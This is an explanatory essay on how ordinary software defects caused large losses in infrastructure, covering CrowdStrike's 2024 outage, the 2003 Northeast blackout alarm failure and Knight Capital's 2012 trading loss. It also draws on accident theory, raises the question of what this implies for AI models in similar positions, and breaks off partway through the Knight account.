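# Software failures in infrastructure and what they show about placing AI models there

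## How an ordinary software error becomes a large loss

Electricity, payments, transport and communications all depend on software. Some of the costliest software failures on record began with the kind of mistake programmers make and correct every day, and the harm was large because other services depended on the software that failed. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Software is Infrastructure* that software has become infrastructure in its own right. For example, when routing software at the French telephone company Orange failed in 2021, the country's emergency numbers stopped working for seven hours.

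Suppose a program keeps a list of twenty values and, because of a programming mistake, tries to read a twenty-first. If the memory just past the end of the list holds an unrelated value, the program continues with the wrong data. If the address is invalid, the program crashes. When that happens on a Windows desktop, the user usually loses only some unsaved work and restarts the program. Windows gives each application its own private memory, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, so a crash in one application leaves the others and the operating system running.

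The same line of code can do more damage in a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel code shares a single memory space, and a crash there stops the whole machine. If the driver loads whenever the machine starts, restarting may only repeat the crash, and if a supplier has sent the same driver to every customer, every customer's machines can stop at once. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024 that caused crashes in this way. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces them to a request for the 21st value in a list of 20, in software whose driver loads early in start-up.

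### Defects and positions

A *defect* is a mistake in code, data, configuration or installation that can make a system behave wrongly. Many defects stay *latent* for years, meaning that they are present but harmless until particular conditions arise. The *trigger* is the event or combination of conditions that makes a defect take effect. The faulty list request does no damage until a record calls for the twenty-first value, and that record is the trigger.

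*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes a "fault", which lies dormant until some input activates it, from a "failure", which occurs when the service users receive departs from the correct one. According to the paper, most of the faults left in large, complex software become active only under rare and intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. Testing finds the faults that are easy to trigger, so those that survive into service disproportionately have unusual triggers.

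A component's *position* in a larger system consists of what depends on it, what it is allowed to do, and what can stop its errors from causing harm. Position includes *reach*, the number of machines, people or transactions that one error can affect, and *authority*, what the component can do without anyone's further approval. A component can have a lot of one and little of the other. A spelling checker on a billion computers has enormous reach but almost no authority, because the writer accepts or rejects each suggestion, while the program in a patient's insulin pump has enough authority to kill, though it affects only that patient. *Consequence amplification* is the increase in harm from the same kind of error when the component has greater reach or authority, or when its errors are harder to stop.

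People often create such positions without deciding to. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. They propose measuring trust by how far a system lacks the means to tolerate its supplier's failures. By that measure, an airline that cannot check in passengers without one vendor's software trusts that vendor completely, even if its managers believe otherwise.

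A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because each failed part shifts load or bad data onto others. When one overloaded server stops, for example, its neighbours take over its traffic and become overloaded in turn. To guard against cascades, designers look for a *safe state*, a condition a system can fall back to in which a failure interrupts service without loss of life or property. Windows has something close to a safe state. Some system crashes are deliberate halts by drivers or operating system functions that have detected corruption and would put data at risk by carrying on (Microsoft, 2007). Whether halting is safe also depends on where the computer is used, since a halt that protects data on an office computer would be very dangerous on one steering an aircraft.

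### The size of a loss

A simple piece of bookkeeping separates the defect from its consequences:

L = N × h × T

Here L is the loss, N the number of units affected (machines, customers, flights), h the average harm per unit per hour, and T the average number of hours until someone has stopped the failure and repaired the unit.

In an invented example, a programmer writes the faulty list request into a function that ends up in two products. One is a reporting program on 40 computers in a single office, where the staff go back to last week's version within half an hour. The other is a driver on 200,000 computers, which crash during start-up, cannot download a fix over the network and wait 30 hours on average for a technician. In both cases, each affected computer costs its owner $50 an hour. That figure understates the loss from the driver, since a computer that won't start costs more than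 a reporting program that won't run, but using it for both keeps h fixed so that only N and T change.

| Where the defect sits | N | T (hours) | L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reporting program in one office | 40 | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| Driver, sent to every machine at once | 200,000 | 30 | $300,000,000 |
| Driver, stopped after 1% of machines | 2,000 | 30 | $3,000,000 |
| Driver, sent to all, but machines recover without it | 200,000 | 0.5 | $5,000,000 |
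| Driver, stopped after 1%, and machines recover without it | 2,000 | 0.5 | $50,000 |

The loss grows 300,000-fold from the first row to the second, although the defect is the same. The lower rows show how much two ordinary precautions reduce the loss. A *staged rollout* cuts N by releasing a change to a few systems first and extending it to others only if those keep working. Having a safe state cuts T, because a machine that detects repeated failed starts can boot without the new driver.

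The table understates the worst case because it treats N and T as independent. When people must repair machines by hand, T grows with N. If a fixed workforce restores R machines an hour, the average machine waits N/2R hours. The loss is then hN²/2R, so it grows a hundredfold when ten times as many machines fail.

The formula gives the size of a loss but not its likelihood, so a planner who wants an expected loss has to multiply L by a probability, which is usually far harder to estimate. The software's position can also raise that probability, since code on 200,000 differently configured machines will encounter more unusual combinations of conditions than code on 40.

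The size of the loss from an error also depends on the conditions around it. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, US officials then counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other conditions were missing, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood that had no warning. A record of small losses is therefore weak evidence that a component's position is safe, since the error may not yet have coincided with the worst conditions.

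### Perrow, Reason and Leveson on the causes of accidents

Researchers developed most of these ideas by studying reactors, aircraft and hospitals before anyone applied them to software updates. Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. But the combination misled them, and their trained responses made the accident worse.

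Perrow drew two concepts from the case. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot follow. It has *tight coupling* when there is so little slack between its parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take the class if a lecturer falls ill. Perrow argues that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and bring it down, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls this a "system accident" or "normal accident" because it is inherent in the system, though it may be very rare. He distinguishes it from the much more common accident caused by a component failure that better care would have prevented.

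That distinction can be hard to apply before an investigation is finished, because an accident that seems inevitable may turn out not to have been. The abstract of Perrow (2011), *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, presents the Fukushima meltdown as an example of what inevitable accidents lead to. A year later, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denied that Fukushima was a normal accident, because the plant's owner had by then admitted to ignoring warnings, among other things.

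In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguishes active failures from *latent conditions*. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions, which he likens to "resident pathogens", arise from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. They include understaffing, time pressure and alarms that nobody trusts as well as design mistakes, so the term is broader than "latent defect". Reason pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

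Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of past disasters to AI, object that Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. That is a little unfair to Reason, who wrote in the same article in which he described the model that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns. But the image does encourage readers to treat failures as random. A reader who sees five slices may multiply five small probabilities and feel safe, but the result is wrong if one false assumption has made a hole in the same place in all five.

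Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that an accident can happen without any part failing. She describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. But catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, but someone had wrongly assumed that leaving the controls unchanged would be safe.

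Leveson concludes that safety is a matter of control, and that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces limits on how a system's parts interact. She also distinguishes safety from reliability. You can measure how reliably a valve opens, but calling it safe is meaningless unless you say what plant it is in. Safety depends on a component's position, so a component that is perfectly safe in one system may be dangerous in another.

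Two decades later, Leveson goes further in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. She argues that software does not "fail" the way a worn part does, and that most losses involving software come from mistaken requirements, in which the program does what its developers intended but the intention was unsafe. Reading past the end of a list does not fit that description, since nobody intended it. Her account is still useful here because it directs attention to the missing control rather than the error. A reviewer of the invented driver would ask why one bad read could stop a machine and why nothing limited the number of machines. Leveson defines risk by how effective the controls are, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. On that view, the formula above is useful mainly for showing that the controls that matter are those that keep N and T low.

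### Can such accidents be prevented?

Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that some of these systems could do so much harm that society should abandon them, shrink them sharply or redesign them completely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson call this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They accept that backup devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that redundancy is the only remedy Perrow considers, and that it is among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen its coupling or add interlocks. They can prepare for an accident without foreseeing its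 cause, as they do when they put lifeboats on a ship.

Perrow and his critics are closer than this suggests. Perrow does consider looser coupling, and he praises modular designs, in which a failure stays inside its module. Both sides cite air traffic control as a system that became safer when its designers separated its parts more. They still disagree, mostly about the trade-offs. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though they grant that tight coupling often adds efficiency and extra functions. Perrow doubts that owners will give these up while competition pushes them to run faster and the public bears part of the cost of accidents.

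Reason's view is closer to the engineers', because he thinks an organisation can find and fix latent conditions before an accident happens. But he writes that efforts to limit dangerous errors will never fully work, so systems must also be able to contain the damage.

The year 2000 problem was a large test of whether software failures spread, and the result favours the optimists. Programmers around the world corrected code that stored years as two digits before the date changed. Some systems still failed, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow himself took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The test was unusually easy, though, because this defect, unlike most latent ones, had a trigger date that everyone knew years ahead, and the whole world was watching.

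Under Perrow's own classification, most losses that start from an ordinary coding or installation mistake count as component failures, which better care could have prevented. The dispute over whether accidents are inevitable therefore matters less for these losses than it seems. Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining how the damage spreads.

### AI models in the same positions

Companies and public bodies now use AI models in places where they used to use conventional software. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as a large language model, can take on many tasks that its developer did not specify. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, so it has authority in the sense defined above.

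Developers mostly assess such models one at a time, by their scores on standard tests. Kroll and colleagues regard good scores as necessary but insufficient because, as Leveson argues about the valve, safety depends on the system around a component, and the scores describe only the component. They also argue that older ideas about safety still apply to AI. Leveson expects AI to worsen an existing problem in industrial plants, where operators supervise the automation that runs the process and often lose track of its state.

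Neither argument settles how far the parallel with conventional software holds. A model can make mistakes without an attacker or any intent to deceive, and these errors may differ from coding defects in how they arise, how they spread and how people can correct them. A misread list can stop every machine running the software that reads it, and it remains an open question what this implies for AI models with the same reach and authority.

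## The failed alarm before the 2003 Northeast blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. Two hours earlier, a programming mistake had stopped the alarm software in an Ohio control room, and nobody there had noticed. The software had almost no authority, since it could not open a switch or shut down a generator, and its failure affected only one company's computers. The failure still did harm because the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that their part of the grid was healthy.

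### What a control room does

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so power plants have to generate it as customers use it. It flows along every path open to it, and when one line goes out of service, the others immediately take on its load. In 2003, about 140 control rooms in North America each balanced supply and demand for their own area. The utility FirstEnergy ran the one for northern Ohio. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), watched over FirstEnergy's area and 36 others. The fullest account of how they worked on the day of the blackout is the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up the next day.

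Operators follow a rule called "N minus 1", which requires them to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. They usually do this by raising output at some power plants and lowering it at others. As a last resort, they deliberately cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding.

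Operators can follow the rule only if they know what has failed. Instruments at power plants and substations send readings to the control room, often every few seconds, and no person could follow them all. The control room's computers therefore raise an audible and visual alarm when a switch changes position or a measurement passes a limit. FirstEnergy had used its system, GE's XA/21, since 1995. The company had last given it a major update in 1998 and had already decided to replace it. The system's alarms had failed before, but not in the way they failed that afternoon.

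Control rooms also use a *state estimator*, which combines the readings into one consistent picture of the grid, and *contingency analysis*, which uses that picture to calculate what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. FirstEnergy had had problems with its contingency analysis since 1995, and investigators found no sign that anyone consulted it on 14 August. MISO's contingency analysis was still under development.

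### From the first error to the cascade

MISO's monitoring tools failed first. At about 12:15 its state estimator began producing results with large errors because its data still showed a disconnected line in Indiana as working. An analyst corrected this by 13:00. While looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. By then a tree had put another line out of service in southern Ohio, and the estimator failed again because it still treated that line as working. MISO's tools did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

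At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a large generating unit near Cleveland, had shut down. FirstEnergy had to import more power over its lines to replace the unit's output, but the grid could still survive another loss.

The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's operators at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up behind it. The main server that ran the program failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Both servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They had not told the operators about the server failures. One operator's log has an entry marked 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not establish whether he wrote it then or later, and found no sign that he mentioned the loss to anyone.

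People outside FirstEnergy noticed trouble before its control room did. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called about a line the two companies shared, which had disconnected and reconnected itself five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this. AEP called again at 15:19, having confirmed the event from equipment at its own end, and the FirstEnergy operator answered that he saw no problem because he had no alarms. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat some of their own instrument readings as a "fluke".

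By then FirstEnergy had lost the first of its main lines, which run at 345,000 volts (345 kV). Power lines sag on hot days and under heavy load because metal expands as it heats. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to three of these lines. When a line touches a tree, current flows to the ground, and protective equipment disconnects the line.

| 345-kV line | Time of final disconnection | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Reason |
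|---|---|---:|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | Tree |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Tree |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | about 120% | Overload that looked like a short circuit |

From 15:35, more calls came in from power plant operators reporting strange voltages. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes and warned that the plant might not stay connected much longer. A FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble must be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 one of his colleagues finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. A few minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

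After three large lines were lost, their load moved to the smaller 138-kV lines. Sixteen of those eventually failed, and parts of Akron lost power. The extra load then moved to Sammis–Star, the last heavily used 345-kV path into the area from eastern Ohio. The relay protecting Sammis–Star, like others of its type, divided the line's voltage by its current. A low result normally means a short circuit, but an overloaded line with depressed voltage also gives a low result. The relay therefore disconnected Sammis–Star, although the line had not touched a tree and had no fault.

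This began the cascade. Relays elsewhere reacted to the overloads in the same way and disconnected more undamaged lines. The failures came slowly at first, but most happened within about three minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The cascade ended where the disturbance had weakened with distance or where it met stronger parts of the network.

The area that lost power had been using 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates that the Task Force collected put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. In Canada, gross domestic product fell by 0.7% that August, and workers lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

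### The race condition

The defect in the alarm software was a *race condition*, a mistake that makes a program's result depend on which of two processes acts first. It can occur whenever two processes change the same data and nothing prevents them from doing so at the same time.

Suppose a program keeps its alarms in numbered slots, and each slot also holds the number of the next slot to read. The last alarm is in slot 6, and slot 7 is free. Processes A and B each have a new alarm to add.

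1. A looks for a free slot and finds 7.
2. B looks for a free slot before A has filled it, and also finds 7.
3. A writes its alarm into slot 7, makes slot 6 point to slot 7, and records 7 as the end of the list.
4. B writes its own alarm into slot 7, which erases A's. It then looks up the end of the list, finds 7, and makes that slot point to the new alarm, which is also in slot 7.

Slot 7 now points to itself, so a program reading the list goes from 6 to 7, then to 7 again, and never reaches the end. The program keeps running, and may use the processor heavily, but it will never handle another alarm. Both alarms would have been added correctly if A had finished before B began, so the usual remedy is a lock, which makes B wait until A has finished.

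The failure in Ohio followed the same pattern as this invented example. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, described the failure in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once. On 14 August they did, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

Finding the mistake took about eight weeks. The blackout had come three days after a Windows worm called Blaster began to spread, and GE did not at first rule out a connection, although the XA/21 did not run on Windows. About six people at GE, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, went through roughly a million lines of alarm-handling code. They could reproduce the failure only by adding deliberate delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

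Slowing the program helped because the two processes had to collide within a few milliseconds. If a delay stretches a one-millisecond gap to one second, the other process, arriving at a random moment, is roughly a thousand times more likely to fall inside it. Ordinary testing doesn't add such delays. According to Unum, customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the defect. One test machine would take about 340 years to run that long.

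Unum doubted that more testing would have found the bug. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, told The Register that this was the wrong lesson, because the makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software. Both may be right, because testing is a poor way to find a collision that lasts milliseconds, but a design that lets only one process write to the list prevents the collision.

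The three million hours were also less reassuring than they sound. Only an unusual combination of events on the monitored equipment triggered the defect. An alarm program handles more events when the grid is in trouble, so this kind of defect is probably more likely to appear when operators most need the alarms.

### Why the backup server did not help

FirstEnergy kept one server on standby in case another failed. When the main server stopped at 14:41, all its programs moved to the backup as designed. These included the alarm program, which was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

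A second server protects against faults confined to the first, such as a broken disk or a faulty power supply, but not against a problem in the software or data that both use. Treating FirstEnergy's two servers as independent would have overstated the alarm's reliability, a mistake that Reason's Swiss cheese image can encourage.

The restart failed for a related reason. At 15:08 the start-up checks correctly confirmed that the server and all its expected processes were running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, lists this missing test among the causes. A full test would have exposed the failure at 15:08, less than three minutes after the first main line was lost. A "cold" restart of the whole system finally fixed the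 problem early the next morning. Staff had discussed one during the afternoon but decided against it, partly because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was in danger.

The transmission lines had the same weakness as the servers. The N-minus-1 rule assumes that when one line fails, the others will probably hold for the next half hour. NERC judged that the three lines that failed would have been extremely unlikely to do so at random in so short a time, given calm weather and clear ground beneath them. But all three ran above trees that the same company had failed to cut, and each loss added load to the remaining lines and made them sag further.

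### Why silence is worse than a visible fault

Apart from its alarms, FirstEnergy's system mostly kept working. It collected accurate readings, let the operators control equipment, and passed its data to MISO and AEP. The loss of the first line was therefore visible to anyone at FirstEnergy who opened the right screen. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take as long as 59.

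Because nobody knew the alarms had failed, their silence gave the operators a reason to reject what callers told them. If a working alarm system catches 99 line failures in 100, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds that a line has failed about a hundredfold, and an operator can reasonably doubt a caller who reports otherwise. The FirstEnergy operator who dismissed AEP's report reasoned this way, but the alarms had been out for an hour. If his screen had gone blank, he would have had no reason to doubt the caller.

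FirstEnergy's alarm program also had no safe state. When it failed, it looked the same as when it had nothing to report. A railway signal, by contrast, should show red when it loses power, so that its failure stops trains.

The operators did have clues. About 90 minutes passed before anyone became suspicious, and on an ordinary day NERC would have expected scores of routine alarms in that time. Paper charts driven by the same computers drew flat lines while the servers were down. But it is hard to notice that something has stopped happening, particularly on a busy afternoon. FirstEnergy also had no wall map of its network, as many control rooms did, on which a lost power line might have stood out. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, said in The Register that people should be suspicious of a system that is behaving abnormally well.

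### Did the defect cause the blackout?

By 15:05, just before the first main line failed, the alarm had been dead for 51 minutes, but its failure had done no damage. The Task Force that investigated the blackout found that the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses at that point, including the loss of that line. The investigators did not attribute the blackout to a software bug, though people often do.

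It named four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the system around Cleveland and Akron was.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that conditions were getting worse.
- FirstEnergy did not keep trees away from its lines.
- MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, did not give effective help in diagnosing the problem.

The alarm belongs to the second group, and even there the Task Force blamed the company's practices more than the code. FirstEnergy had no procedure to ensure that operators knew whether their tools were working, no good way to test the tools after a repair, and no alternative display. NERC went further and refused to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause at all, just as it refused to count a tree's contact with a line, because both resulted from decisions that people made or failed to make.

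NERC counted something as a cause only if it was necessary for the blackout. It therefore left out the weak voltages around Cleveland, which are central to the Task Force's first group, because they had not started the chain of events. It included the lack of any warning that the alarm had failed, reasoning that operators who knew of the failure could have acted. That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on what the operators would have done next.

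A working alarm could not have saved the first line, Harding–Chamberlin, because it was carrying only 44% of its rated load and would not have set off a limit alarm before it failed. But the operators would have learned of the loss at 15:05. They would then probably have believed their callers, warned MISO and started looking for ways to relieve the other lines. The rules allowed them 30 minutes to do this, but the second line failed after 26.

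Load shedding would have prevented the wider blackout. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, though it might not have saved Star–South Canton, which was about to touch its tree again. Later, with more lines out of service, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the head of the federal energy regulator, told reporters that with such a cut the blackout "would have been a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Those 1,500 megawatts are about 2.4% of the load that the whole region lost.

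They also amount to more than a fifth of the electricity Cleveland and Akron were using. An operator would have had to deliberately black out that many people to prevent a failure that had not yet happened. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator. The company had no automatic load shedding that would have acted in these conditions, and it could cut off few customers by remote control. The Task Force recommended that legislators protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines.

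MISO's experience is also direct evidence that working alarms may not be enough. Its computers raised alarms when they received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's lines. But the alarms identified only the switch, and operators had to look up which line it belonged to. The operators missed the alarms and did not discover the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line until that evening.

A working alarm would have given FirstEnergy up to an hour to prevent the cascade, though the company might well have failed to use that time. Trimming the trees would have been a surer remedy because it would have prevented the three failures that started the blackout. But NERC calculated that even with every tree trimmed and every alarm working, the voltage around Cleveland might have collapsed that afternoon if the Perry plant had shut down as well as Eastlake 5.

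### Mandatory rules, and an alarm for the alarm

In the autumn of 2003, GE sent a correction to every XA/21 customer, more than 100 utilities. The Task Force put little of its effort into the code. The first of its 46 recommendations, which it called the most important, was to make the grid's reliability rules mandatory.

At the time of the blackout, the grid's reliability standards were still voluntary. The industry had founded NERC, then the North American Electric Reliability Council, in 1968 after an earlier blackout in the Northeast. NERC wrote the standards but relied on peer pressure to uphold them. It counted seven violations of its policies in the events of 14 August but could not fine anyone for them. Power companies funded the regional councils that paid for NERC, and its members voted on the rules, so the companies had a large say in how strict and clear those rules were.

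Congress changed this in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can certify an organisation to write mandatory standards, which take effect once the Commission approves them (Federal Register, 2026). Both the Commission and the organisation can enforce them. NERC, now a corporation instead of a council, is the certified organisation.

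One of the resulting rules directly addresses what happened in Ohio. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1) requires every transmission operator, and every body that balances supply and demand, to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails. *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018-1(i)) places the same duty on regional coordinators such as MISO. NERC's board adopted both in May 2016, almost 13 years after the blackout. In Canada, British Columbia made TOP-010-1 mandatory in October 2020, and the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* still includes IRO-018-1(i) on its 2026 list.

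The guidance to TOP-010-1 gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a heartbeat monitor, the alarm program sends a signal at regular intervals, and a second program warns the operators if the signal stops. This keeps them from mistaking a lack of alarms for good news, as happened in 2003. An earlier draft required the monitor to be "independent". NERC removed the word, so the monitor may be part of the same computer system. Under the guidance, though, a stalled alarm processor must not stop the monitor too. Without that condition, the monitor could fail as FirstEnergy's backup server did.

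The rule lets the utility choose the signal. A heartbeat that shows only that a program is running could have continued all afternoon at FirstEnergy, because the alarm program was still running while it looped. The program also passed the start-up checks at 15:08. A stronger test sends an artificial alarm through the whole system every minute or so and checks that it appears on the operators' screens.

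## Knight Capital's unintended orders in August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, sent stock exchanges millions of orders that no customer had asked for, after a technician missed one computer while installing an update. The orders cost Knight more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program had much more authority than FirstEnergy's alarm program, which could only inform people, because it sent orders without anyone's approval. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

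### What an order router does

US shares trade at many venues, and a single venue may not have enough shares on offer to fill an order. Brokers therefore use an *order router*, a program that selects where to send each order. Knight's router, SMARS, received each customer order, called a *parent order*, from other parts of the firm's system. It sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares each had available. For a parent order to buy 300 shares, for example, it might send a child order for 100 to one exchange and a child order for 200 to another.

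Every time a child order executes, meaning that someone takes the other side of the trade, the router must deduct those shares from the parent order, and it must stop sending child orders when no shares remain. If it fails to do this, it can go on trading with the broker's own money. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone for about 1% or more, so errors in SMARS could also move prices for everyone else.

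### The abandoned function and the reused flag

SMARS contained a function named Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight left the code on the servers that handled live orders, and an order with the right setting could still start it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up executed shares and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter earlier in SMARS's sequence of steps so that another application could use it.

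In simplified form, Power Peg had been a loop that sent a child order, added the executed shares to a count, compared the count with the parent order, and then stopped or repeated. Moving the counter took the comparison out of the loop, so the loop could no longer end. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because nobody was using it, and the defect lay latent for seven years.

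In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared a new programme for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the programme had won approval only a month earlier, though the SEC did not list time pressure among the causes of Knight's loss. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no setting that tells the router which function to run. Setting the flag to "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code, which was safe only if Knight first removed Power Peg from every server.

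SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July Knight copied the new code to a few of them at a time, and a technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing the code in stages tested very little, because the exchange's programme had not started and the updated servers presumably had no live orders of the new kind to handle.

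The flood of orders happened only because all these mistakes occurred together. If the technician had updated the eighth server, Power Peg would have been gone. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have run the wrong function but stopped when each order was filled. If the new code had used a new flag, that server would not have started Power Peg. Testing the new code would not have exposed the danger, because the new code worked. The problem was that one server differed from the other seven, which a routine comparison of their files would have shown.

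### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer's order to buy 300 shares arrives with the flag set to "yes", and each child order is for 100 shares.

| Step | A server with the new code | The eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| SMARS reads the flag | Runs the new code | Runs Power Peg |
| Three child orders execute | The order is full | The order is full, but Power Peg has no working count |
| Next action | Stops | Sends a fourth child order, then a fifth, and so on |
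| Shares traded | 300 | About 1.9 million, if the order matched the day's average |

Another part of Knight's system did record that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

### What 45 minutes cost

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged roughly 19,000 executions per customer order and about 1,500 per second. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

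Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The firm seems to have lost the money when it sold the overpriced shares back into the market, as Popper (2012) reported the next day in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million.

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, $460 million comes to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, an earlier stop would have saved most of the money:

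| Orders stopped after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |

The even rate is a simplification. The more Knight bought of a stock, the further it pushed up the price, so it probably got worse prices on later purchases. If prices moved in proportion to the size of Knight's position, the loss would grow with the square of the time, and a stop after ten minutes would have limited it to about $23 million. The flow of unwanted orders probably also grew during the morning, because one of Knight's attempted repairs spread the fault to more servers. The table therefore probably understates what an early stop would have saved.

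### Warnings and a repair that made things worse

The first warning came before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for the new programme that were meant for pre-market trading. From about 8:01, these orders caused a Knight system to send automated emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them after the opening either, when they could have helped staff find the cause.

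Unlike the operators in Ohio, who did not know that anything was wrong, senior staff at Knight saw the trouble as soon as the market opened. Positions were piling up in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's system could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account took in positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these were coming from. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, raised no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

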